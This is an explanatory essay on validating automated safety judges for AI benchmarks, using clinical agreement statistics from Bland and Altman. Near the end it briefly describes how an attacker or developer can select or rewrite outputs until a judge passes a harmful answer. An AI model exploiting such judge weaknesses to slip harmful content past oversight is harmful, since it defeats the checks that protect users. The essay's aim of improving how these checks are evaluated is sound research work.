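# Why correlation with human ratings does not validate an automated safety judge

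## What an automated safety judge does and how it is usually validated

An automated safety judge is a language model or trained classifier that scores another model's output or labels it safe or unsafe. AI developers and academic researchers use these judges in safety benchmarks, which are sets of requests or scenarios that measure how often a model helps with harmful tasks or misbehaves in other ways. A benchmark run can produce thousands of answers, and people often read only a small sample of them. Researchers compare the judge's results with human ratings of that sample and usually report the match as a correlation or a single agreement score. Medical researchers faced the same problem earlier, when they had to decide whether a new instrument could replace an established one, and they settled on different statistics.

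### From a request to a benchmark score

A researcher sends the model under test a request for harmful instructions from HarmBench, a public collection of such requests, and stores the answer. The judge then receives the request, the answer and written criteria. *Beyond Creed* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods, used two chat models as judges. They were instructed to assess whether the answer gave material help towards the harmful goal, and to ignore disclaimers if usable help came with them. Each judge returned a label (refuse, comply or borderline), a confidence figure and a reason.

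The researcher repeats this for every request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, for which the judge labels the answer unsafe. For example, 30 unsafe answers to 200 requests give a rate of 15%. The researcher must first decide how to count borderline answers, which can affect the rate.

Other benchmarks use a judge to rate the degree of harm. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) scores reports written by AI research agents from 0 to 5 and averages the scores; human experts gave a mean of 2.12 and the judge 2.31. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, such as sycophancy or sabotage. Its judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main figure, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts scoring 7 or more.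 A threshold like this turns a graded score back into a verdict, so scoring a transcript one point too high changes the result if it should have received a 6, but not if it should have received a 2.

Judges also differ in where their criteria come from. Llama Guard and WildGuard are trained classifiers: their developers tuned them on labelled examples to recognise unsafe content. A prompted chat model is a general-purpose system that receives its criteria as written instructions, which a researcher can rewrite without training anything. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the general case as

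$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the material to be judged, $C$ the context (mostly the prompt), $\oplus$ the joining of the two, and $\mathcal{E}$ the resulting score or label. The formula has a practical consequence. The measuring instrument is the model and the prompt together, and a change to either makes a new instrument. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing models on several kinds of input, accordingly identifies its judge by model name and prompt version.

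### Why researchers use judges at all

Human rating is expensive, partly because judging harm often requires specialists. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work on psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance that involved more than 170 clinicians. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. The project's automated evaluations covered more than 1,000 conversations in each of the three areas, and the company can rerun them on a new model without bringing the clinicians back.

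Human rating is not feasible at larger scales. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. At one minute per conversation, one person would need roughly 21,700 hours to read them all once, or more than ten years of full-time work. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives cost and time as the reasons researchers turned to automated grading.

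Judges can also be more consistent than people. When Gupta and colleagues had models score the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, though GPT-5 varied a good deal. The case for using judges is strong, and few of the evaluations described here could be as large as they are without them. But these advantages don't establish how good any particular judge is.

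### The basic statistics

For graded scores the usual statistics are correlations. Let $h_i$ be the human score and $j_i$ the judge score for response $i$, with means $\bar h$ and $\bar j$. Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(j_i-\bar j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (j_i-\bar j)^2}}$$

and measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line, whichever line that is. Spearman's correlation is the same formula applied to ranks,

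$$\rho = r\big(\mathrm{rank}(h),\,\mathrm{rank}(j)\big)$$

and measures how far judge and human put the responses in the same order. Both run from −1 to 1.

Comparing the judge's safe/unsafe labels with human labels, which serve as the reference, gives four counts. "Positive" means unsafe throughout. True positives (TP) are responses that both human and judge label unsafe, and true negatives (TN) are those that both label safe. False negatives (FN) are responses that the human labels unsafe but the judge labels safe, and false positives (FP) are those that the human labels safe but the judge labels unsafe. $N$ is the total number of responses.

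*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, checked a GPT-4o-mini judge against human labels on 200 responses. Humans labeled 112 responses unsafe and 88 safe. The judge labeled 13 of the unsafe responses safe and one of the safe responses unsafe, which gives TP = 99, FN = 13, FP = 1 and TN = 87.

| Statistic | Formula | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | $(TP+FN)/N$ | Share of responses that are unsafe by the human reference | 56% |
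| Percent agreement | $(TP+TN)/N$ | Share of responses with the same label from both | 93% |
| Sensitivity | $TP/(TP+FN)$ | Share of unsafe responses that the judge flags | 88% |
| Specificity | $TN/(TN+FP)$ | Share of safe responses that the judge passes | 99% |
| Precision | $TP/(TP+FP)$ | Share of flagged responses that really are unsafe | 99% |
| Cohen's kappa | $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$ | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0.86 |

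In the formula for kappa, $p_o$ is the percent agreement written as a fraction. The term $p_e$ is the agreement to be expected if judge and human labelled independently, each at their own overall rate:

$$p_e = \pi\hat\pi + (1-\pi)(1-\hat\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the prevalence and $\hat\pi$ the share of responses that the judge flags. In the example, $\pi$ is 0.56 and $\hat\pi$ is 0.50, so $p_e$ is 0.50 and an agreement of 0.93 gives a kappa of 0.86. Half the sample was deliberately drawn from responses the judge had labelled unsafe, so the prevalence and sensitivity describe this sample, not the whole benchmark.

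Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are equal when safe/unsafe labels are coded as 1 and 0. Reporting both for such labels therefore adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

### The usual validation

Typically, researchers take between 50 and 300 responses, have two or three people label them, and report one main coefficient for how well the judge matches those labels. *Reading Scene States* (2026), a study of safety failures in models that process images, is a recent example. Three annotators rated 50 responses, and the judge matched their majority verdict on 92%, with a kappa of 0.78. The paper concludes that agreement is high. It also reports the attack success rate on those 50 responses, which is 80% by the human majority and 72% by the judge, while the individual annotators range from 76%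 to 82%. Agreement of 92% means four disagreements, and the gap of eight percentage points is also four responses, so in all four disagreements the judge must have passed a response that the human majority counted as a successful attack.

Papers usually describe kappa with an adjective. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". A "substantial" kappa may measure agreement between two humans or between two judges, rather than between a judge and a human. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the "substantial" kappa of 0.692 is between two human experts. In *Beyond Creed*, the "substantial" 0.637 is between two judges, and it rises to 0.705 when the labels are reduced to two. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, uses "substantial" for a kappa of 0.66 between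 the judges Llama Guard and WildGuard; other pairs of judges reached only 0.47 and 0.48. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) requires an average kappa of at least 0.6 among three judges, but acknowledges that "agreement alone cannot determine which labels are correct."

Error rates also need to be named carefully. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* compares its judge with human labels on 270 responses. The judge missed 26 unsafe responses, which is 9.6% of all the responses but about 13% of the unsafe ones. The paper reports 9.6% as the false negative rate and describes it as missing one violation in ten, but a false negative rate, like sensitivity, is calculated over the unsafe responses only.

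Some validations report more than one agreement figure. *MUSE* gives a human–human kappa of 0.56 as a baseline for its judge–human kappa of 0.61. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* reports two coefficients for its graded score on 313 responses: 0.98 for consistency, which is unaffected by a constant offset between judge and human scores, and 0.63 for absolute agreement, which such an offset lowers. Reporting only the 0.98 would have been accurate but would have misled readers about how closely the judge's scores matched the human scores.

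### What laboratories have measured

The best-documented laboratory example is Bloom. After settling the judge's instructions, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Anthropic's shorter account of the tool gives the lower end of the range, with 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

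The 0.86 correlation therefore measures how closely Opus 4.1 and the humans agreed on the order of 40 transcripts, three or four per behaviour. It does not show whether they would score the same number at 7 or above, which is what the elicitation rate counts. Gupta and colleagues recognised this limit and also sorted the scores into low, medium and high bands. They found the most consistent agreement in the low and high bands, and no systematic error in the few cases where one side scored low and the other high. The band comparison is better evidence for their purpose than the correlation, though it still rests on 40 transcripts. They add that the two leading judges probably did well partly because the team had refined the prompts on those models' failures.

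Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a check that looks similar but measures agreement between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the even-handedness of paired answers to politically opposed requests. Other models then graded a subsample, and GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Anthropic also correlated the overall even-handedness scores that different graders gave to the tested models, and found r = 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The evaluation covered only six models, so that correlation is based on very few points. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time, from which Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show how often the model graders agree with human graders.

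A third correlation comes from OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave by having it answer real conversations from an earlier model's deployment. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model release, forecast and later observed rates correlated at r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is good evidence that the simulation resembles deployment, but no evidence that the grader is accurate, because the same grading procedure produced both sets of rates and an error common to both would leave the correlation intact. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, and they warn that the procedures may be imperfect.

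### Ranking models, estimating rates, deciding on single responses

The value of each of these figures depends on what the judge is used for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes all the main uses. It compares seven models by how often their answers to difficult prompts are not unsafe. It estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with one model would violate the harassment policy. It also describes automated scanning that blocks unsafe outputs in real time.

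A judge that is too harsh can still rank models correctly if it is about equally harsh on all of them. Relying on the ranking therefore requires evidence that the judge's errors do not depend on which model wrote the answer. This needs checking because, in studies noted by AISI, language-model graders favoured outputs from their own model family, or longer ones. The grader must also stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards because graders, policies and datasets have changed.

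Equal harshness does not help when a judge is used to estimate a rate, because the figure itself has to be right, and this is hard for rare behaviours. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% would flag about 100 safe turns in every 100,000, more than ten times the harassment figure above. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may lack precision for rare behaviours. Its report on sensitive conversations compares this to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if the disease affects one person in 10,000. Validating a judge on a few hundred responses, half of them unsafe, cannot show whether its specificity is 99.9% or 99.99%.

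Decisions on single responses are the most demanding use because errors no longer cancel out. A judge that is right on average can still block a user's harmless answer. Validation for this use has to show how far a single judgment can be from a human's or, for verdicts, the judge's sensitivity and precision on the traffic it will handle. Such decisions also occur within benchmarks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* uses its judge to clean a dataset as well as to compute attack success rates. In one of the GPT-6 Astra tests, a model facing n attacks succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them, so one false alarm can turn a success into a failure. If a judge with a specificity of 99% scored 100 safe answers and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63%.

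## Why clinical measurement rejected correlation as evidence of agreement

Medical researchers compare a new instrument with an established one when the new one is cheaper, quicker or safer for the patient. In the 1970s they commonly reported the result as a correlation coefficient. Two British statisticians, J. Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, independently noticed a problem with this around 1978. *Agreed Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2012) describes the two studies that led them to notice it.

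A cardiologist showed Bland a comparison of two ways of measuring stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat. The two methods correlated significantly across a group of patients. The researchers had also taken several pairs of measurements on each of 20 patients, and because only one patient's readings gave a significant correlation, they concluded that the methods did not agree. Bland realised that if a patient's stroke volume stays constant, the readings vary only through measurement error, and there is no reason to expect the errors of two separate methods to correlate. Testing 20 patients at the 5% level would then produce about one significant result by chance, however well the methods agreed. Altman's case showed the opposite problem. Two observers had measured patients' legs and knees, and the correlation was 0.99 even for their least reliable measurement.

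Altman and Bland published their objections in *The Statistician* in 1983 and, in a version for doctors, in the *Lancet* in 1986.

### Correlation measures association

*Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) compares two peak flow meters, which measure how fast a person can breathe out. Seventeen people blew into both, and the readings had a correlation of 0.94. Yet the two meters could differ by almost 80 litres per minute in either direction, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use. Correlation is perfect when the points lie on any straight line, but perfect agreement requires them to lie on the line where both readings are equal.

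Their simplest example uses calipers that grip a fold of skin and so measure two thicknesses of fat. Halving every reading gives a second set that correlates perfectly with the first, although each original reading is twice the halved one.

The proof takes two lines. Replace each judge score $j_i$ by $j_i' = a + b\,j_i$, where $a$ is any shift and $b$ any positive stretch. The mean changes in the same way, so the shift disappears from the deviations and the stretch cancels in Pearson's formula:

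$$j_i'-\bar{j'} = b\,(j_i-\bar j)$$

$$r(h,j') = \frac{b\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(j_i-\bar j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\;b\,\sqrt{\sum_i (j_i-\bar j)^2}} = r(h,j)$$

Spearman's correlation is even less sensitive, because it doesn't change as long as the responses stay in the same order. If the judge in Anthropic's Bloom tool scored every transcript one point lower, its Spearman correlation with human ratings would stay the same, but the reported elicitation rate could fall.

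Measurements from real instruments can also correlate strongly and still disagree. In *Applying the Right Statistics*, Bland and Altman (2003) re-examine a comparison of an X-ray method and a photon method for measuring bone density, which had a correlation of 0.98. When they added the line of equality to the published graph, nearly all the points fell on one side of it, because one method tended to read higher than the other. They also cite a study of 40 kidneys in which volumes measured by ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging differed by about 25%, a difference that a correlation would not have revealed.

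### An invented judge with a correlation of 0.92

An invented judge makes the problem concrete, because its faults are known exactly. Suppose that humans score responses for harm from 0 to 100, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation (SD) of 20. The judge's score is

$$j = 10 + 0.7\,h + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with an SD of 6, unrelated to the human score. The correlation follows from the covariance of the two scores and their standard deviations:

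$$\mathrm{cov}(h,j) = 0.7 \times 20^2 = 280, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(j) = \sqrt{0.7^2 \times 20^2 + 6^2} \approx 15.2$$

$$r = \frac{280}{20 \times 15.2} \approx 0.92$$

The judge gives an average of only 73 to responses that humans score at 90, yet most benchmark papers would present its correlation of 0.92 as strong validation. Anyone who knew the formula could correct the scores by subtracting 10 from each and dividing the result by 0.7. The judge would then match the humans on average at every level of harm, but its correlation would still be 0.92, so a researcher cannot use the coefficient to determine whether the judge needs this correction.

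### The spread of the sample and the significance test

Correlation also depends on which cases the researcher includes. Bland (2005), in *Measuring agreement between measurements*, explains this with a simple model in which each reading is the true value plus an independent error. If the true values have variance $\sigma_T^2$ and the errors of the two methods have variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, the expected correlation is

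$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_A^2)(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_B^2)}}$$

If both methods have errors with an SD of 5, their correlation is 0.94 in a sample whose true values have an SD of 20, but 0.50 in a sample whose true values have an SD of 5. The instruments are the same in both cases. In the stroke volume study, each patient's true value was constant, so the expected correlation was zero.

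Altman found the same pattern in two published studies of blood pressure monitors. Diastolic pressure varies less from person to person than systolic pressure, and it gave the lower correlation in all 11 comparisons. One study reported systolic correlations of 0.97 or more and the other reported 0.66 to 0.83, but systolic pressure varied nearly three times as much among the patients in the first study. A reader who took the coefficients as a measure of the monitors' quality would have been misled by how much the patients' blood pressure varied.

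Many researchers add a significance test, but this does not show agreement. The test checks whether the data are compatible with no linear relation, and Bland and Altman remark in the 1986 paper that "it would be amazing" if two methods designed to measure the same quantity were unrelated. It would also be surprising if a judge's scores were unrelated to those of human raters who had read the same criteria. With 50 responses, a correlation of only 0.3 is significant at the 5% level.

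Correlation is still useful as a first check. Bland and Altman accept in their 2003 paper that it provides some evidence that two methods measure the same underlying quantity. A judge that correlated poorly with human ratings across a wide range of harm would probably not be measuring harm as humans understand it, and a researcher could reject it on that ground. A judge with a high correlation passes this check, but the correlation doesn't show how large its errors are.

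### Why comparing means also fails

Some researchers instead ran a paired t-test, which tests whether the mean difference between two methods is zero, and took a non-significant result as agreement. Bland recalls a study of newborns' gestational age that used this rule.

The rule fails because large errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean. In the 1986 paper, the peak flow meters had a mean difference of −2.1 litres per minute, with a 95% confidence interval from −22.0 to 17.8. The interval includes zero, so the meters would pass the t-test despite their large disagreements on individuals. The paper also compares a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through the skin, with an established monitor. The mean difference was 0.42 percentage points, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.70, so the oximeter would fail the test because the interval excludes zero. But nearly all the individual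 differences lay between −2.0 and 2.8 points, and Bland and Altman judged the oximeter good enough to replace the older method.

The result also depends on sample size. The invented judge averages 38 and the humans average 40. With 50 responses, a paired t-test would miss this difference in roughly six samples out of ten, and with 500 it would almost always detect it. If a non-significant difference counts as agreement, collecting less data makes the judge more likely to pass.

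Altman and Bland also rejected a third analysis, in which researchers fit a regression line and test whether its slope is 1. Measurement error in the method on the horizontal axis flattens the line. In their 2003 paper, they simulated two measurements with no bias between them and still obtained a slope of 0.84, significantly below 1. Human harm ratings also contain error, so a slope below 1 does not by itself prove that a judge compresses the scale.

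### May the new method replace the old?

Bland and Altman start by asking whether a hospital can replace an established method of measurement with a new one. They distinguish this from calibration, in which a laboratory tests an instrument on known quantities. In most clinical comparisons nobody knows the true value, and the established method has errors of its own. The hospital therefore needs to know how far the new method's reading is likely to be from the old one's, and whether a difference of that size would change what the doctor does.

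Bland and Altman suggest that a difference of 10 litres per minute between peak flow meters would not affect the treatment of patients, while one of 100 probably would. The acceptance limit, which is the largest error acceptable for the intended use, lies somewhere between the two. No statistical formula supplies this limit. Bland and Altman call it a matter of clinical judgment, note that it may vary with the purpose, and advise researchers to set it before the study. Researchers who set it afterwards can choose a limit that fits the differences they found.

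The international standard for automatic blood pressure monitors, ISO 81060-2, sets acceptance limits of this kind. *Validation of the AViTA BPM636 upper arm blood pressure monitor* describes the two criteria in the 2013 edition, neither of which involves a correlation. The first is that, across all pairs of readings, the mean difference between monitor and reference must not exceed 5 mmHg, and the SD of the differences must not exceed 8 mmHg. The second is that when the differences are averaged for each person, the SD of those averages must stay below a maximum that depends on the overall mean difference. *Beyond the Cuff*, a 2026 review of cuffless monitors, gives the same limits of 5 and 8 mmHg for the 2018 edition.

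The standard also controls the sample, so a manufacturer cannot pass by testing only people with ordinary blood pressure. *Non-invasive Sphygmomanometers* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2021), the Indian edition, which is identical to the 2018 international text, requires at least 85 people and 255 valid pairs of readings. At least 5% of the reference readings must have a systolic pressure of 100 mmHg or less, at least 5% must be at 160 or more, and at least 20% at 140 or more.

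A device can pass without every reading being close. *Validation of the ABPMpro ambulatory blood pressure monitor in the general population* (Roth, Bothe and colleagues, 2023) reports a mean systolic difference of 0.7 mmHg and an SD of 7.3 in one of the device's two modes, which is inside both limits. If the differences follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between about −14 and +15 mmHg. A doctor can calculate that range from the published mean and SD, but not from a correlation of 0.95, and may decide that it is too wide for some decisions.

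An acceptance limit can also depend on the quality of the reference. *Cardiac Output Monitoring* (Odor, Bampoe and Cecconi, 2017) describes a common rule for devices that measure how much blood the heart pumps per minute: accept a new device if its percentage error is below 30%. The rule assumes that the reference method is precise to about ±20%. If the new device has the same precision, the two errors combine to $\sqrt{20^2+20^2} \approx 28\%$, which is rounded up to 30%. But if the reference is precise to ±10%, the rule would wrongly accept a new device with an error of ±28%. Odor and colleagues therefore want each study to measure the precision of its own reference.

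Judge papers rarely have anything equivalent. The adjectives they use to describe kappa values are a poor substitute, because the cut-offs for each adjective stay the same whatever the judge is used for.

### How medical practice changed

Statisticians liked the 1983 paper, but in Bland and Altman's words "measurement researchers just carried on correlating". Clinical colleagues asked for a less mathematical version with a worked example, so Bland and Altman wrote one for the *Lancet*. It became the most cited article in that journal's history.

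Altman and Bland were not the first to object to correlation. In *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, they credit Westgard and Hunt, who in 1973 called the correlation coefficient "of no practical use" for comparing methods, and Donald Mainland, who made similar comments in 1955. They also offered a replacement, the limits of agreement, which is the interval expected to hold 95% of the differences between two methods. Researchers could calculate it without special software, and Bland and Altman published it where people who tested instruments would see it. Bland and Altman (1992), in *Comparing Methods of Clinical Measurement*, add that researchers tend to imitate the analyses in earlier papers. This habit had spread the use of correlation and later spread the use of limits of agreement.

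Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues (2012) measured the change in *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a review of 210 studies published from 2007 to 2009. They found that 178 of the studies, or 85%, used limits of agreement. Fifty-eight still used correlation, often alongside limits of agreement, and 38 compared means. Twenty studies, about 10%, relied only on methods that the reviewers considered inappropriate.

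The 85% probably overstates how far practice had moved. Zaki and colleagues searched for papers containing the word "agreement", so they may have missed researchers who correlated two instruments and described the result in other terms. Their suggestion that up to one in ten validated instruments may be inaccurate does not follow, because a good instrument can have a bad validation study. Still, the review shows that a research field can change its standard statistic within about 25 years. It also reports little dispute about the case against correlation, although critics have faulted nearly every alternative, including limits of agreement.

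### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A harm score has no physical unit, so a score of 60 means something only under a particular set of written criteria, whereas a difference of 5 mmHg means the same on every correctly calibrated monitor. Some medical scales also lack physical units. Bland and Altman point out in *Agreed Statistics* that a doctor can't interpret a depression score of 21 without knowing which questionnaire produced it, and that scores from different questionnaires are not interchangeable. Similarly, if humans rate responses from 1 to 5 and the judge rates them from 1 to 10, subtracting one score from the other is meaningless. For methods with different units, the 2003 paper recommends using the new method's reading to predict the old one's and reporting a 95% prediction interval, which shows how far off the prediction may be for a single case.

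Even when the judge and the human raters use the same scale, equal differences in score may not represent equal differences in safety. Moving from 10 to 20 might mean a slightly less careful refusal, while moving from 70 to 80 might mean that the answer now includes a working recipe. Benchmark designers therefore can't take their acceptance limit from a general convention. They have to work out how an error of a given size would affect their own result, such as how many responses would cross the threshold between safe and unsafe.

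Human raters are not instruments, but clinical measurement also relies on people. In a standard blood pressure validation, the reference is the mean of readings by two people who listen through a stethoscope. They make mistakes, and according to the 1986 paper, even a perfect new method will fail to agree with an old one that varies a lot. But two observers who report different pressures are estimating the same physical quantity, while two raters who disagree about an answer on self-harm may have read it equally carefully and hold different views of what counts as harmful. The clinicians in OpenAI's study may have disagreed both because of careless errors and because of different values. Averaging their ratings would reduce the effect of the errors but would not settle the difference over values.

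The most serious difference from blood pressure measurement is that model responses can adapt to the judge, while a patient's blood pressure does not adapt to the monitor. A developer may train a model on the judge's scores, or an attacker may keep rewriting a request until the judge passes a harmful answer. Suppose a developer generates ten answers to one request, all of which humans would score 60, and keeps the one that the invented judge scores lowest. The judge gives such answers 52 on average, but the lowest of ten would average about 43, because the developer has selected the answer whose score was lowered most by noise. A validation on unselected answers would underestimate this gap between the judge's score and the humans', so the researcher needs to validate the judge on responses selected in the same way. The blood pressure standard has a similar rule for patients. If there is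 objective evidence that a monitor may be inaccurate in a particular group, the manufacturer must test it on people from that group, with at least 35 more subjects if the monitor has already passed the general test.

Even with these differences, correlation is not evidence of agreement. The invariance proof is algebraic, so it holds for any two sets of graded scores, even if they have no unit or the reference is wrong. The sample's spread also affects correlation outside medicine. A benchmark that publishes its judge's figures instead of human ratings has replaced one method with another, and its readers need to know how much that could change the results.

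Safe/unsafe labels coded 1 and 0 can't be shifted or stretched the way scores can, so a correlation of exactly 1 does mean that the judge and human gave identical labels. But real judges' correlations are below 1, and the coefficient doesn't show whether a judge missed unsafe responses or flagged safe ones.

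## Systematic bias: judges that score too high or too low

For graded scores, the simplest error that correlation hides is systematic bias, the average of judge score minus human score. On a harm scale, a positive bias means that the judge rates responses as more harmful than people do on average. Researchers can calculate it in one line from the data they used for the correlation. For example, *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* reports mean judge and human scores that give a bias of +0.19 on a scale from 0 to 5. But a single average can also mislead, because a judge may score mild responses too high and serious ones too low, and these errors can cancel out.

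### Constant and proportional bias

Bias is constant if it is the same at every level of severity, and proportional if it changes with severity. Suppose that the judge's scores follow a straight line in the human scores, with random noise $\varepsilon$ around it:

$$j = a + b\,h + \varepsilon$$

The average difference between judge and human at a human score of $h$ is then

$$\mathrm{bias}(h) = a + (b-1)\,h$$

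If $b$ is 1, the bias equals $a$ everywhere. If $b$ is below 1, the judge compresses the scale, and the bias falls as responses become more harmful. The invented judge from the previous section has $a = 10$ and $b = 0.7$, which gives this pattern:

| Human score | Average judge score | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | +7 |
| 40 | 38 | −2 |
| 50 | 45 | −5 |
| 80 | 66 | −14 |

The mean bias is only −2 because the average human score is 40 and the errors at the two ends of the scale largely cancel. The same judge would have a mean bias of +4 on a sample with an average human score of 20, and −11 on a sample with an average of 70.

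The compression matters most when a benchmark uses a cut-off to label responses safe or unsafe. If the cut-off is 50, the judge's average score reaches it only when the human score is about 57, so on average the judge labels responses that humans score between 50 and 57 as safe. If human scores follow a normal distribution, 11% of all responses fall in that range, which is more than a third of the 31% that humans would call unsafe.

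### Plotting the differences

A researcher can check for such a pattern by plotting each difference, $j - h$, against the average of the two scores, as Bland and Altman did for clinical instruments. A constant bias produces a level band of points above or below zero, while a proportional bias tilts the band.

Plotting the differences against the human score alone would be misleading. If a rater scores one response too high by mistake, its human score rises and its difference falls, so the point moves to the right and down. Many such mistakes produce a downward slope even if the judge has no bias. Using the average largely avoids this, because

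$$\mathrm{cov}\!\left(j-h,\ \tfrac{j+h}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{var}(j)-\mathrm{var}(h)\right]$$

The band is therefore level if the two sets of scores have the same spread. For the invented judge, the variances are 232 and 400, and the difference falls by about 0.28 points for every one-point increase on the horizontal axis. The plot can mislead if one set of scores contains much more random error than the other, because that also makes the spreads unequal.

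If two sets of scores have the same spread but correlate imperfectly, grouping answers by either set can make the other look compressed. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), a study of social bias in model answers, groups answers by the judge's score and finds the human scores "more compressed", with people scoring higher than the judge at the low end and slightly lower at the high end. This pattern alone doesn't show that people used a narrower range than the judge.

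### Fitting a line when human scores contain error

Regression can estimate $a$ and $b$ directly, but error in the human scores flattens an ordinary regression line, and the effect can be large. Suppose that each response has a true severity, meaning the average score that a very large group of raters would give it, and that a single human rating adds an error with an SD of 10. The invented judge now follows the true severity, which still has an SD of 20. Ordinary regression on the human ratings would give, on average, a slope of

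$$0.7 \times \frac{20^2}{20^2+10^2} = 0.56$$

and an intercept of 15.6. The researcher would report a bias of +11 at a score of 10 and −20 at 80, although the true figures are +7 and −14. Averaging nine independent raters would reduce the problem, bringing the slope to 0.68.

Deming regression allows for error in both variables. It requires the ratio of the two error variances, $\delta$, which is the judge's error variance divided by the human's. With $s_h^2$ and $s_j^2$ for the variances of the two sets of scores and $s_{hj}$ for their covariance, the estimates are

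$$b = \frac{s_j^2-\delta s_h^2+\sqrt{(s_j^2-\delta s_h^2)^2+4\delta s_{hj}^2}}{2\,s_{hj}}, \qquad a = \bar j - b\,\bar h$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 36/100, or 0.36, and the formula gives the correct slope of 0.70 and intercept of 10. If the researcher assumed equal error variances instead, the estimated slope would be 0.63.

The ratio is hard to estimate for language-model judges. Several people can rate the same responses, and the spread of their ratings gives the human error. Repeated runs of a judge don't show all of its error, because it can give the same wrong score every time, perhaps because of a misleading phrase in the answer. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, scored each answer three times with two judges and found average SDs of 0.28 and 0.40 points on a 100-point scale. A researcher who relied on such repeats would set $\delta$ close to zero.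 In the example, this would give a slope of 0.83 and hide over 40% of the compression. It is safer to calculate the slope for a range of plausible ratios and report how much it changes.

Heinrich Passing and Wolfgang Bablok published another method in 1983, for comparing laboratory measurements. Its slope estimate, $b$, is the median of the slopes between every pair of points, with a small shift to correct for negative ones. The intercept is the median of $j - b\,h$. Outliers have little effect, and the researcher need not supply an error ratio, but the method assumes a straight-line relation and random errors whose spreads are in proportion to the slope.

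Users of Passing–Bablok regression usually conclude that two methods are comparable if the confidence interval for the slope includes 1 and the interval for the intercept includes 0. Like the paired t-test, this check is easier to pass with a small sample. The fitted line also doesn't show how far individual scores lie from it.

### Why coarse scales cause difficulty

Both methods suit scores with many possible values, such as ratings from 0 to 100 or averages over several raters. Many judges use a scale from 1 to 5, on which a judge and one human rater can produce only 25 combinations of scores. Many responses then share the same combination, and Passing–Bablok regression ignores comparisons between them. The slopes between the remaining pairs of responses take only a few values, such as 0, ½, 1 and 2, so the median can be exactly 1 even if the judge compresses the scale.

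On a short scale, a rater can score the most harmful responses too low but not too high, so the errors depend on severity. The standard forms of both regressions assume that they do not. For such data, a table that counts every combination of human and judge scores is more informative than a fitted line. Researchers can also report the average judge score at each human score, but if the human scores come from a single rater, this will exaggerate the compression, just as ordinary regression does.

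### Measured bias in language-model judges

Tiwari's study is a good example of reporting, although it concerns the general quality of answers, not their safety. A small GPT-2 model produced 300 answers to 100 questions, and nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Two small open-weight models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, judged the answers using the same written criteria. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, regardless of direction.

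| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) |
| Bias | +23.04 (20.30 to 25.72) | +9.54 (7.04 to 12.00) |
| Mean absolute error | 27.71 (25.67 to 29.89) | 18.64 (16.96 to 20.45) |

The intervals for the two judges' correlations overlap almost completely, so the correlations alone give little basis for choosing between them. The judges differ clearly in bias. Both scored answers too high on average, but LLaMA's bias was more than twice Qwen's. The bias and absolute error together imply that about 92% of LLaMA's total error came from answers it scored higher than the humans did, compared with 76% for Qwen.

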